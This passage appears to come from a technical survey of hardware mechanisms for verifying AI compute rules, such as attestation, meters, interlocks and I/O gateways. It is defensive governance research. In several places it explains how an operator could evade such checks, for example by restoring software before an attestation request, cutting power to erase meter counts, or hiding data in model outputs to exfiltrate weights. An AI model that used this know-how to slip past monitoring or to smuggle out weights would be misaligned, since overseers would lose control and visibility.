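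*Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes CAGE, a system that avoids new hardware. The untrusted driver prepares a dummy task that contains no sensitive data. A small monitor program in the most privileged part of an Arm processor checks the task's code and description against the user's signatures, replaces the dummy with the real task and submits it to the accelerator. StrongBox uses a similar monitor for GPUs on older Arm devices.

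ShEF, Salus and ccAI put the check in FPGA circuits, as WADJET does, but these three forward each message as soon as they have checked it. Part of a job can therefore already be in the accelerator when a later message fails the check.

| Design | Unit it checks | Where the check runs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | Group of commands | Modified GPU (emulated) | 17 to 33% |
| CAGE | Whole task | Monitor software on the CPU | 0.6 to 5% on a GPU, 10 to 16% on an FPGA |
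| StrongBox | Whole task | Monitor software on the CPU | 5 to 15% |
| ShEF | Each message | FPGA circuits | Almost none, up to 3.8 times the running time with protected memory |
| Salus | Each message | FPGA circuits, plus a TEE on the CPU | 0 to 5% on the FPGA side |
| ccAI | Each packet | FPGA circuits, plus a confidential virtual machine | 0.05 to 6% |
| WADJET | Whole job | FPGA circuits | About 10 microseconds per job |

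The overheads are not directly comparable, because most of the other designs also encrypt the user's data and WADJET does not. Graviton also assumes an attacker who is stronger in one respect and can tap the server's memory bus and the link to the GPU, but cannot open the chip packages.

Whose approval each design requires matters more for enforcing a rule. In Graviton the application holds the key, and in CAGE the user signs the task. Both protect a customer's work from a dishonest host, even if that work is training a forbidden model. WADJET gives the decision to a separate authority. A regulator could adopt the whole-task check from any of these designs, but it would have to take the approving key away from the user.

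### Requiring several signatures

If a single authority approves jobs, whoever holds its key can start any job. Several researchers have therefore proposed that a large training run start only after every required party has signed. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons.

Part of this is possible with ordinary key release. A model's owner could split the key k into a random number a and a second number b = k ⊕ a, where ⊕ compares the two bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Neither a nor b alone reveals anything about k, but a TEE that receives both can recover it as a ⊕ b. If a regulator held a and the owner held b, the operator could run the model only if both agreed. This wouldn't bind the owner, who already knows k, or affect a training run that starts from random weights.

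Covering those runs would require the chip itself to reject unsigned work, as WADJET's accelerator does. But WADJET's authority and gate share one secret key. Two rival governments could not use it as it stands, because each would need the key to approve jobs and could then approve them alone. A multi-party version would need public-key signatures, with the gate checking one from each government. Besides the lack of a prototype, Ansari lists open questions about who would keep the keys, how to choose the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add.

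Waiting a few hours for approval would hardly matter before a two-month run. Restarts are harder to handle, because large runs often stop after a hardware fault and resume from a saved copy. If each approval works only once, every restart needs new signatures, possibly at night. If one approval covers any number of restarts, the operator could stop the approved run and use its approval to start a different one, unless the signatures also cover the saved copy.

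Governments would also have to decide which jobs need signatures. Petrie and colleagues suggest exempting small, isolated clusters. If governments adopted that exemption, the hardware would have to confirm, before starting a job, the cluster's size and that its outside links were too slow for it to join a larger cluster. Otherwise an operator could divide 10,000 chips into a thousand exempt groups of ten and then reconnect them.

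### When the jobs are very small

Admission checks work well for facts that are already fixed when the job starts. They can establish which chip will do the work, that it has loaded approved code, that the right party has agreed to the start, and, with a record of used approvals, that nobody has reused one. For the example data centre, that covers the rule about the approved model, provided the operator has to use that model's protected weights. It does not cover the limit of 10^24 training operations, because the centre would reach that limit only after 28 hours of training.

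WADJET's jobs, however, were much shorter than that. The two types ran for a median of 0.7 and 2.1 milliseconds, so a training run on such an accelerator would need a continuous stream of approvals. Each approval is an admission check on one multiplication, but the stream works as an execution check on the whole run, because the authority can stop approving jobs at any moment and the accelerator will soon run out of work. If the 10,000 chips in the example needed a new approval every millisecond, they could perform only about 10^16 more operations after the last approval, a hundred-millionth of the limit.

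The authority would also get an exact upper bound on computation. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes about 2 × M × N × K operations, and the authority sets all three sizes. It could add up the operations in the jobs it had approved without trusting any meter on the operator's premises.

Approvals at that rate would be hard to supply. Each second, the example data centre would need ten million of them, or roughly 1.3 gigabytes of sealed jobs. If the authority were 10 milliseconds away and each chip waited for one approval before requesting the next, the chips would be idle about 90% of the time. The authority would therefore have to send approvals in advance, and WADJET's approvals don't expire, so the software can save them and use them later in the same order. An hour's supply would in effect be a one-hour licence, letting the centre perform another 3.6 × 10^22 operations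 after the authority had stopped approving jobs.

Ten microseconds per job could also be too slow for a modern GPU. In the language-model test by Asad and Grunseid, the CPU sent the GPU an instruction about every 24 microseconds. Adding ten microseconds to each would make a step of text generation take about 40% longer. A gate in dedicated silicon should be faster than one on a small FPGA. The authority could also seal a bundle of instructions as one job, but larger jobs would give it fewer chances to intervene.

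Even with a faster gate, the authority wouldn't learn what the computation is for, just as it doesn't with a bare licence. A run of 10^24 operations, split into one-millisecond jobs, consists of a trillion multiplications, none of them suspicious by itself.

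## What can change after a job has been admitted?

An approval that covers one millisecond of work has little time to go out of date, but most admission checks would have to hold for much longer. If a verifier checks a server in the example data centre on the first of the month and the server runs until the thirty-first, the check establishes only the server's state on the first, even though the rule applies all month. Attacks that exploit the gap between checking a fact and relying on it are called time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) attacks.

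Banks and colleagues rank these attacks among the most common against remote attestation and name the nonce as the usual countermeasure. A nonce stops a device from reusing an old answer, but a program can still change after the device gives an accurate answer, or change and revert before the verifier requests one.

### How old is a fresh report?

An attacker may be able to reuse an attestation report that lacks a nonce. WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features, such as message summaries, inside AMD's confidential virtual machines and Nvidia's confidential GPUs so that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, cannot read the messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that before the security firm's audit, the system's reports contained no random value from the user's app. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have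 saved its report and connection keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta now includes a random number from each connection in the report.

A new signature can still cover old facts. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, a draft internet standard (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), calls evidence fresh if it includes the nonce, and does not require the device to collect its other facts again. For example, the recorded hash of a bootloader normally changes only when someone updates the bootloader.

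Birkholz and colleagues give a test for the age of the fact itself. Let a be the time between sending the nonce and judging the report, and b the time between recording the fact and signing it. The verifier accepts the fact as recent only if

a + b < the longest age it will tolerate

If a server booted 30 days ago and responds within two seconds, a is two seconds but b is 30 days. The verifier also has to trust the device to report b accurately.

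The CPU measures a confidential virtual machine's software at launch and repeats that measurement in later reports, so a request with a new nonce returns the same launch hash whatever has changed inside the machine since. The TEE prevents many changes from outside, but Gloria Z points out that someone who takes over the running kernel can modify programs, swap shared libraries or alter configuration files from inside.

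### A game that ordinary attestation loses

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the problem for microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and appliances. In one of its examples, an attacker reprograms a city's electricity sensors to send false readings, then restores the correct program just before the daily check. Keeping the schedule secret doesn't help, because the malware can detect the request arriving over the network and erase itself.

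Their definition takes the form of a game between the verifier and an attacker.

1. The verifier chooses a starting time, t₀.
2. The attacker gets full control of the device's software and may run the attestation function as often as it likes.
3. At a later time, t₁, the attacker receives a new challenge.
4. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts its answer as proof of the expected program, although program memory held something else at any time between t₀ and t₁.

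A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. To learn whether a device has stayed clean for two hours, the verifier sets t₀ two hours before the challenge. An attacker can easily win against ordinary attestation by changing the program, running the altered version, restoring the original and then answering the challenge truthfully.

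One way to catch changes after admission is to check the device more often. In *ERASMUS* (2017), a device measures itself on a schedule and stores the results, so a verifier can later see what it was running at each of those times. Malware that enters and leaves between two measurements still goes undetected. To catch all such malware, the device has to measure itself again before the fastest possible malware could finish and leave.

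De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues calculated what this would cost. They assumed that the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles. Measuring 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million cycles, about half a second on a typical chip of this type. The share of time left for the device's real work is then less than

1 million / (1 million + 3.6 million) = 21.7%

The device would spend nearly 80% of its time checking itself, and faster malware would make the figure worse.

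### Hardware that records the last change

Their alternative, RATA, adds a small circuit that monitors every write to program memory, whether by the processor or by a component that writes to memory directly. When a write occurs, it stores the time in a protected field. Software can read this field, but any attempt to change it resets the device.

The field is part of the memory that the device attests. The device answers a challenge with

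H = HMAC(k, program memory including the time of the last change)

where HMAC is a keyed hash and k is a one-time key that the device derives from its secret and the challenge. The verifier checks H and then checks that the last change came before t₀. Malware can restore the original program, but restoring it is also a write, so the circuit records a new time. An attacker who reprograms the chip through a cable has to restart it, and a restart updates the field too.

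Many microcontrollers lack a trustworthy clock, so a second version stores a challenge instead of a time. After any change to the program, the circuit copies the next challenge it receives into the field. If the field still holds Monday's challenge at Friday's check, the program hasn't changed since Monday's check. The device must confirm that each challenge came from the verifier, because malware could otherwise resubmit Monday's challenge after changing the program.

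De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues proved both versions secure under their definition and checked the circuits with automated verification tools. Including the attestation system that both versions build on, the version with a clock adds 1.4% to the processor's logic and the version without one adds 3.8%. Checks also become faster if the verifier already knows the program, because the device then has to attest only the 32-byte field, which takes about a tenth of the time needed for 4 kilobytes.

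An AI server would be much harder to monitor this way. The microcontrollers have at most about 64 kilobytes of memory and execute instructions only from the part reserved for programs. A server loads and unloads programs all day, so the time of the last change would nearly always be recent, and a useful record would have to show what had changed. RATA also does not monitor data memory, where the equivalent of a model's weights would be. The security proof assumes that the attacker cannot alter the hardware, cause faults in it or extract its secrets, which is a large assumption when the attacker could be an operator with the machine on its own premises.

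### Settings outside the hash

The operator can sometimes alter a program's behaviour without changing anything the verifier measures. Trail of Bits' 12-week audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Several of the eight would have left the attestation valid while undermining what users thought it guaranteed.

For example, after the CPU had taken its measurement, the system read a file of environment variables (short settings that Linux passes to programs). Someone inside Meta could have added a variable that made the system load a malicious library, which could then have copied every message to another server. The users' apps would still have received the approved hash. Meta now restricts the characters these variables may contain and rejects dangerous variables.

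The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. The host supplies these tables, so a malicious host could have described a fake device with permission to read and write any part of the virtual machine's memory. Meta added a boot program that checks the tables, so that tampering changes the measurement.

Two other flaws involved missing checks. The users' apps relied on the security patch level reported by the firmware, which compromised firmware could falsify, when they should have read it from AMD's signed certificate. The servers running the language models did not verify the GPUs' attestation.

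Meta fixed 16 of the issues before launch, partly addressed four, and gave reasons for leaving the remaining eight, all of which were minor. Trail of Bits regards the problems as gaps in implementation rather than basic flaws in TEEs, but expects other systems to repeat them. That is fairly encouraging for a company that wants its system to be secure and invites auditors to look for mistakes, but an operator evading a rule has the opposite incentive. If the operator helps write the approved software, it could deliberately leave a harmless-looking setting unmeasured, and the verifier's reviewers would have to find it.

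### Extending the measurement past launch

Designers can reduce these gaps by making each measured component check whatever loads next. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes such a chain. AMD's security processor measures the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's settings and a small initial file system. That file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main one against it before use. The main file system contains an agent that prepares attestation reports and a loader with a list of permitted packages and their hashes.

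Some components, such as AI models and the containers that hold serving programs, load after launch. The agent checks each one against a log kept by Cloudflare, an outside company, and includes the proof in every report. The CPU then signs a hash of all the agent's evidence, so one signature covers both the launch and the files loaded afterwards. The virtual machine also shuts down if the GPU fails its own attestation.

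If the measured code blocks everything that isn't on its allowlist, the software's identity can stay fixed for the whole job. Engineers would call such an image sealed. Tinfoil's boot program similarly enforces a measured configuration file. Meta makes it easier to keep the image sealed by removing unneeded services and by starting new virtual machines for new software instead of updating running ones.

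The later links in this chain depend on software, however. The CPU measures the loader and the agent at launch but doesn't check whether they keep working as written. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the kernel and rewrites the agent in memory, the agent may keep reporting approved files. Meta regularly reboots all the virtual machines, which should remove an intruder that exists only in memory but doesn't repair the flaw the intruder used.

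Meta's evidence also expires. Approval of the base software lasts for weeks, approval of a model lasts for months, and the signature on the list of withdrawn files lasts for 24 hours. An operator who blocked new lists would soon have its reports rejected. For WhatsApp, rejection would cut off the users. It wouldn't by itself stop a training run, so someone would have to set another penalty for an expired report.

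### The same program with different data

A general program's behavior depends on its inputs, even if its image is perfectly sealed. A training framework, for example, adjusts a model's weights to fit whatever data it receives. The same framework could improve a small permitted model and later train a forbidden one without any change to the hashes of its code.

The verifier could also require a hash of the weights and data. This works best for serving, where the weights should stay the same throughout the job and a later mismatch would show that somebody had replaced them. Training changes the weights at every step, so the hash from admission is out of date after the first step. The verifier would have to track the changes or limit how many steps the program may take.

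Researchers have also developed control-flow attestation, which records the path a program takes as it executes. This might show that the operator had used a program's training functions. But two training runs that use the same framework on different data can follow the same path, so the record might not distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one.

The five conditions therefore differ in how much an admission check can settle.

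| Condition | What an admission check settles | What can change later | What someone would have to observe during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The chip was within a certain distance when it replied | The operator moves the server | Further timed replies, or a break long enough for a move |
| Party | The right company presented its credentials | The company lets someone else use its access | Who is submitting the work |
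| Software or model | The approved code and weights loaded | Little if the image is sealed; otherwise settings, libraries or weights | Every later load or change |
| Quantity | The size of the allowance | The total grows with every operation | A running count, added up across chips |
| Kind of work | Which programs the operator can use | The same program receives different data or commands | The work itself, or reliable signs of it |

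If a job's software image is sealed, one good check of it stays valid for a long time. But the amount and kind of work the job does are determined only as it runs, so researchers have proposed meters and guarantee processors.

### How often to check

If no hardware keeps a record, a verifier can repeat its check at intervals. Suppose that checks happen every T minutes and that the operator breaks the rule for d minutes, leaving no trace afterwards. If the operator cannot predict when the checks will come, the chance that one falls within the breach is

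p = d / T, when d is less than T

A longer breach is certain to meet a check. With hourly checks, a ten-minute breach has a 10/60 chance of discovery, or about 17%. If the operator does this ten times and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one discovery is

1 − (1 − 1/6)¹⁰ = 84%

The verifier should check at a new random moment within each hour. If the checks always came at the same minute, the operator would learn the pattern after the first few.

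Malware on a microcontroller may need only a fraction of a second, but the forbidden training run in the example needs all 10,000 chips for about 28 hours. An operator could split those hours into short pieces, but each piece risks detection. If forbidden work fills a fraction f of one interval of T hours, the chance of missing it is 1 − f, which is at most e^(−f). Multiplying across the intervals shows that the chance of missing all D hours of forbidden work is at most e^(−D/T), however the operator divides them.

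| One check at a random moment in each | Chance of catching one ten-minute breach | Chance of catching 28 hours of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 17% | Almost 100% |
| Day | 0.7% | At least 68% |
| Week | 0.1% | At least 15% |

The verifier would not even have to check every chip. Suppose it picks one of the 10,000 at random each hour. The forbidden run takes 10⁹ chip-seconds, so the expected number of times the verifier finds a chip doing forbidden work is

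10⁹ / (10,000 × 3,600) ≈ 28

This number is the same whether the operator uses every chip for 28 hours or a hundred chips for four months. The chance of escaping every check is at most about one in a trillion.

This result assumes that the check recognises forbidden work whenever it encounters it, which current attestation reports cannot do. A launch hash reported again every hour would look correct all month, even if the work had changed after launch. The calculation also assumes that the check covers everything the selected chip is doing, including any work outside the attested virtual machine.

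### The operator carries the messages

The timing of checks has to be unpredictable to the operator as well as random. Requests from outside reach the chip through the operator's network, so the operator can see one arrive, stop the forbidden job, restore the approved software and only then pass the request on. If restoring the software takes five minutes and the verifier allows ten for a reply, the checks will not detect the forbidden job, however often they happen.

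The deadline must therefore be shorter than the time needed to hide the breach. Birkholz and colleagues discuss a related weakness in systems that broadcast a marker at the start of each period. An attacker who delays the marker can get old evidence accepted as fresh, even if the network can detect missing or out-of-order messages.

Short deadlines also produce false alarms. If every chip in the example faced an hourly check and one reply in 10,000 arrived late for innocent reasons, the verifier would have to investigate 24 cases a day. Checking one random chip an hour would reduce that to about one every 14 months and would still have a high chance of catching a full training run.

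A protected timer inside the machine could trigger the chip to measure itself at secret times, without warning the operator, and store or send the signed results. AMD's technology already gives a confidential virtual machine a clock whose elapsed time the host cannot influence. But the host can still stop the virtual machine from running, so the verifier would need to treat a missing result as seriously as a late reply.

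A hardware record like RATA's makes the timing of checks less important. A change that lasts ten minutes leaves the same evidence as one that lasts ten hours, but the evidence remains only until the next change, because RATA stores only the time of the latest one. If the operator makes a forbidden change on Tuesday and installs an authorised update on Wednesday, the record shows only Wednesday's time. To prevent this, the verifier would have to read the record before allowing each update, or the hardware would have to add every change to a register that software cannot overwrite, as measured boot does.

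Such a record would still not reveal a forbidden job that ran the approved program on different data. The record persists between readings, but the verifier learns of a breach only when it reads the record. With monthly readings, the operator in the example could finish the forbidden run more than four weeks before anyone found out.

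## What can be checked while a job runs?

An operator can run a different program and restore the approved one before the next check, but cannot erase operations that a protected meter has already counted. Researchers have proposed several checks that run throughout a job, from simple counters to a second processor that handles everything the AI chip sends and receives. Checks with access to more of the work can test more kinds of rules, but they are harder to build and risk exposing more of the developer's secrets.

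### Counters and meters

AI chips already measure much of what a verifier would want to know. Ansari, citing research at RAND, lists counters on Nvidia's H100 for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and data exchanged with the CPU and other GPUs. These counters are little use against a dishonest operator, who can reset them. Confidential mode also normally turns them off.

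A meter could probably work in confidential mode, because a verifier checking total computation needs only one number a day. The chip could hide the detailed readings from the host and sign the daily total, but Nvidia would have to build that feature.

O'Gara and colleagues say a secure meter should count things like arithmetic operations and data leaving the chip, and that nobody should be able to reset it except when authorised, such as at a licence renewal. They say it also needs a protected connection to the component that signs the reading, because otherwise the operator could change the reading before it is signed.

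The meter must also keep its count when the power goes off. Flash memory can do this, but it is slow and wears out, so the chip cannot save the count after every operation. Suppose each chip in the example data centre saves its count once an hour and has no other protection. An operator who cuts the power just before a save erases the record of nearly an hour's work, or 3.6 × 10^22 operations across 10,000 chips. Twenty-eight such cuts would hide a forbidden training run of 10^24 operations. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that holds enough energy to save the count as the power fails. Alternatively, the chip could add a full hour's work to its count at every start. The operator would then gain nothing by cutting the power, though each restart would add slightly too much to an honest operator's count.

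Ansari thinks adapting the existing counters is the cheapest way to build a meter, but also the least secure against a hostile operator. He recommends it for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud companies and recommends more strongly protected designs for treaties.

Even a perfect meter cannot distinguish training a model from serving one to users. To enforce the limit on training, the verifier would have to know which operations went into the same model. Some researchers try to infer the kind of work from physical signals, which is the subject of *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Others get the information from the software running the job.

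### Software that reports on its own work

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system that produces signed statements about how someone trained, tested or used a large model. It runs in a confidential virtual machine on a server with an Intel CPU and one H100.

1. Somebody requests an operation, such as training a model, and sends a fresh challenge (a nonce).
2. The virtual machine, whose software the CPU measured at launch, reads the inputs and hashes them.
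3. The CPU and GPU carry out the operation.
4. The virtual machine hashes the result and adds the GPU's own attestation.
5. It puts the name of the operation, the challenge and all the hashes into the CPU's report, which Intel's attestation software signs.

For training, the report covers five things that the following relation connects:

trained model = Train(dataset, settings, architecture, tokenizer)

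A verifier who accepts the attestation report knows which training procedure and inputs produced the model. The verifier can also link reports to trace a service back to its training data, if the hash of the trained model matches the hash of the model that later answers users.

The dataset is the hardest input to measure. It is often too big for protected memory, so it stays on a disk that the operator controls, and training usually reads its records in random order. If the virtual machine hashed the whole file before training, the operator could alter records afterwards. If it hashed the records one after another as they arrived, the result would depend on their order, so the verifier would have no fixed value to compare it with.

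Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which does not depend on the order. For a dataset that the program reads once, it is

M = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, h is a hash function, ‖ joins the record to its position, and q is a large prime number. Suppose three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, and q is 11. Multiplying the hashes in any order gives 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. If the operator replaces the second record with one whose hash is 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. The prototype uses a prime 2,048 bits long, so that nobody can find a substitute record that leaves the same remainder. Including the position in each hash stops the operator from supplying record 8 when the program requests record 5.

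The cost depends on how much computation each record needs. Hashing a record took about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the operation.

| Operation | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model with 124 million parameters | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Testing that model on multiple-choice questions | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
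| Preparing a small dataset | 236 seconds | 379 seconds |
| Answering a single prompt | 15 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Answering 50 prompts in one session | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |

The single prompt is slow because the system must hash the whole 15-gigabyte model to certify one answer. The times without PAL\*M already include the time added by confidential mode.

The training run in the table used one GPU and roughly 4 × 10^17 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is about one two-millionth of the limit in the example. Chantasantitam and colleagues think that servers could each certify their share of a dataset and combine the hashes, but they leave proofs of distributed training to future work, including what happens if an attacker controls one of the servers.

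A proof in Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, shows that an attacker who controls the host cannot forge or replay a report if Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works as described. The proof covers the exchange of messages, but not side channels, physical attacks, denial of service or the Python code that does the measuring.

The measuring code matters because the attested program is monitoring itself. If a flaw let the training script load a second dataset without hashing it, the report's signature would still be valid. A verifier therefore has to rely on someone's review of the measuring code and the large software libraries it depends on, and each new version needs another review.

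The operator also has to choose to run this software. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a TEE makes records harder to falsify but does not stop a developer from using other software that keeps no records. PAL\*M issues its report when an operation ends, so the verifier would learn of a long training run only after it had finished. A regulator could require developers to train in hourly stages, each starting from the certified result of the last, but the chips would still work if a report were missing.

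### A processor on the data path

The guarantee processor in the flexHEG design would observe the AI chip from outside the training program. Petrie and Aarne say it might read the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use. Each of these could be falsified in some way, but an operator who wanted to disguise a job would have to falsify all of them consistently.

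To stop a job as well as observe it, the guarantee processor needs an interlock, a component on the path that carries data and instructions to the chip. If the job breaks a rule, the interlock stops passing data and the chip soon has nothing left to process. The idea goes back at least to the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which listed an "accelerator interlock" as a component. With an interlock, the verifier can treat the AI chip as a black box, which helps if the verifier doesn't trust the chip's manufacturer.

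The interlock can also encrypt everything that leaves the chip, so that two chips can work together only if their guarantee processors exchange keys. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the operator first declares which chips will communicate. Each guarantee processor then requests approval for that list from an outside authority, or checks a local list, and sends its key only to approved partners. An authority could then allow groups of eight chips to serve a model but refuse to let 10,000 chips form one cluster.

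An interlock close to the chip sees more, but it has to keep up with more data.

| Position of the interlock | Data rate on an H100 | Share of the chip's computing power that encryption would need |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes a second | About 11% |
| On the links between GPUs in a server | 900 gigabytes a second | About 3% |
| On the route to the wider network | 128 gigabytes a second | About 0.5% |

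Dedicated encryption circuits would reduce the burden. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, because a third party could replace it without redesigning the GPU, and Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary.

But a network card can monitor only the traffic between servers. It could stop the servers from combining their work, but the GPUs inside each one would keep running. That might be enough to enforce the limit in the example, since the eight chips in one server would take years to reach it. It would not enforce a rule that a server may run only one approved model. The card might be able to read the GPU's memory directly, but a skilled operator might falsify the reading, and Nvidia's confidential mode blocks such access.

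### Firmware, add-on or new chip

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways of adding these functions to AI hardware.

| Version | What changes | Estimated time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | New code for processors already on the GPU or network card | 2 to 4 years, if integration is easy | The component's maker has to sign it, and a well-timed voltage disturbance may defeat the signature check |
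| Retrofitted | A new network card or add-on board, with an enclosure | 2 to 4 years, if integration is easy | An attacker can separate it from the chip more easily |
| Integrated | A guarantee processor on the AI chip or its circuit board | 3.7 to 7.9 years | It needs the chipmaker's help and does nothing for existing chips |

The estimate for the integrated version is that chipmakers might take one to four years to change all the leading designs, and that older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

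Petrie and Aarne think an independent research effort costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working system. The tasks they list, from the enclosure to software that recognises forbidden work, add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. Even $100 million is less than the price of the 10,000 chips in the example, but it covers only development. They guess that operators would normally tolerate a 1 to 2% increase in costs from running the system, and perhaps 5% if regulations required it.

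In April 2025 they hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. That now looks very unlikely, since the design was still unbuilt a year later. The one prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use in detail, which is much less than an interlock would do.

The software is also unfinished. The guarantee processor would need a description of the computation to determine what kind of work it is, and Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare it. A developer could declare the whole job in advance, so the processor could reject a forbidden job before it started. This doesn't suit models that send different inputs through different parts of the network, because nobody knows the route beforehand. The developer could instead declare each step as it happens, and the processor would check a random sample of these declarations against the chip's actual results.

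Step-by-step declarations would produce a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne assume that a chip performs about ten steps a second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. The example data centre would then generate 100 megabytes a second, or 8.6 terabytes a day. Ten steps a second may be far too low for some work. In Asad and Grunseid's test of text generation, the CPU sent the GPU about 40,000 instructions a second.

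Another option is to let developers use the hardware only through a limited set of approved functions. For example, if those functions could run a model but not adjust its weights, the operator could serve it to users but not train it. This is easier to check, but developers would have much less freedom to write new kinds of program.

### Counting operations without counting them twice

Petrie and Aarne work out one rule in detail, a limit on the number of operations that contribute to a model. They assume that each interlock has a reliable count of its own chip's operations. The difficulty is combining these counts when thousands of chips exchange results.

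A single running total would not work because it could count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 20 operations and sends the result to chip B. B performs 10 more and returns its result with a total of 30. If A adds this to its own 20, it gets 50, although the chips have performed only 30 operations.

Each interlock therefore keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that has influenced its data, and attaches the log to everything it sends. When a log arrives, the receiving interlock compares it with its own and keeps the larger number for each chip:

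L(i) ← max(L(i), L′(i))

Here L(i) is the receiver's entry for chip i and L′(i) is the sender's. The total is the sum of the entries.

| What happens | Log after this step | Total from the log | Single running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 20 operations | A: 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 10 | A: 20, B: 10 | 30 | 30 |
| B sends its result to A, which performs 5 more | A: 25, B: 10 | 35 | 55 |
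| A sends its result to C, which performs 40 | A: 25, B: 10, C: 40 | 75 | 95 |

The log records 75 operations by the three chips. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for all 10,000 chips in the example would take about 280 kilobytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training.

Before a job starts, the operator switches each chip off long enough to clear its memory, and the interlock starts a new count at zero. Otherwise, results from an earlier job could remain in memory without appearing in the log.

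Unlike a plain meter, this method could let the interlocks stop a large training run without interrupting the data centre's approved service. If the data centre serves its approved model on separate groups of eight chips, each group's log contains only eight entries and takes about four years to reach the limit of 10^24. If all 10,000 chips train one model together, their logs merge and reach the limit in 28 hours. The method would work less well if the service itself needed many chips to exchange data.

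An operator could try to evade the count by taking a half-trained model out of the cluster and bringing it back as new "data". Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data and sign its hash. Alternatively, the interlock could accept only data whose hash somebody had recorded months earlier. If a cluster could perform 10^26 operations before its results had to wait three months, a developer would need ten stages and more than two years of waiting to reach 10^27.

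Users' questions are harder to check, because they are new and users want quick answers. An operator could disguise results from one group of chips as questions to another. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of unexplained data and keep a running total. They also think a delay of a few seconds might make it impractical for separate groups of chips to train together, but a delay that long would annoy users.

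The log may also miss relevant computation. An operator might generate a thousand practice solutions for a model to learn from and keep only the best. If the chips that produce the rejected solutions send nothing, their operations never enter the log, even though the search helped to produce the training data.

### Evidence for a later inspection

An older approach lets the chip run unrestricted and saves evidence for inspectors. Yonadav Shavit proposed it for AI regulation in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It builds on proof-of-learning, an earlier technique in which a developer saves copies of a model's weights during training to show how the model was produced. Ansari describes Shavit's scheme as follows.

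1. Firmware on the chip periodically takes a snapshot of the weights, and stores its hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. Inspectors later collect the hashes from a random sample of chips.
3. The developer hands over a training transcript, which explains how it produced the weights.
4. The verifier checks that the transcript accounts for the hashes, on a computing cluster that both sides trust.

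The sample can be fairly small. If 100 of the 10,000 chips in the example had worked on a forbidden model, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That chip's hashes would not match any training run the developer had declared. An operator might claim to have lost the full snapshots, so an agreement would have to treat missing snapshots as a breach.

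Shavit's scheme needs firmware that the operator cannot replace, and Ansari rates it as still requiring research. The scheme also produces only evidence, which inspectors may not see until long after a forbidden run has finished.

Petrie and Aarne would extend the snapshots to the chip's whole memory and take them at random moments. They suggest storing the records on site, like an aircraft's black box, for investigators to open only after an incident. Alternatively, regulators could get access after a delay, once the developer's methods had lost some of their commercial value.

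*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that collects evidence outside the chip. A gateway sits on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. It hashes the contents of all traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the traffic. The verifier can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the work the operator declared. With 3,200 random challenges, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who has falsified one record in a thousand.

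The gateway could be added to existing data centres without changing the GPUs. The design does not require the operator and the verifier to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, let the operator see every hash that goes to the verifier and let the verifier check the operator's equipment. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either side reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two.

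The gateway is meant to stop the results of a hidden job from leaving the cluster. It does not prevent the job itself, because it monitors only the cluster's boundary. An operator could still conceal information in a model's answers, since rerunning the model to check them doesn't always reproduce the same words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape even with checks. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the 10,000 chips in the example could leak up to 2 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about 46 days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage.

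Cankaya and colleagues have simulated parts of the gateway in software but say the whole design still needs testing. They expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers several months.

The proposals ask quite different things of the operator.

| Check | Conditions it could test | Effect on a breach | What the operator has to do | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
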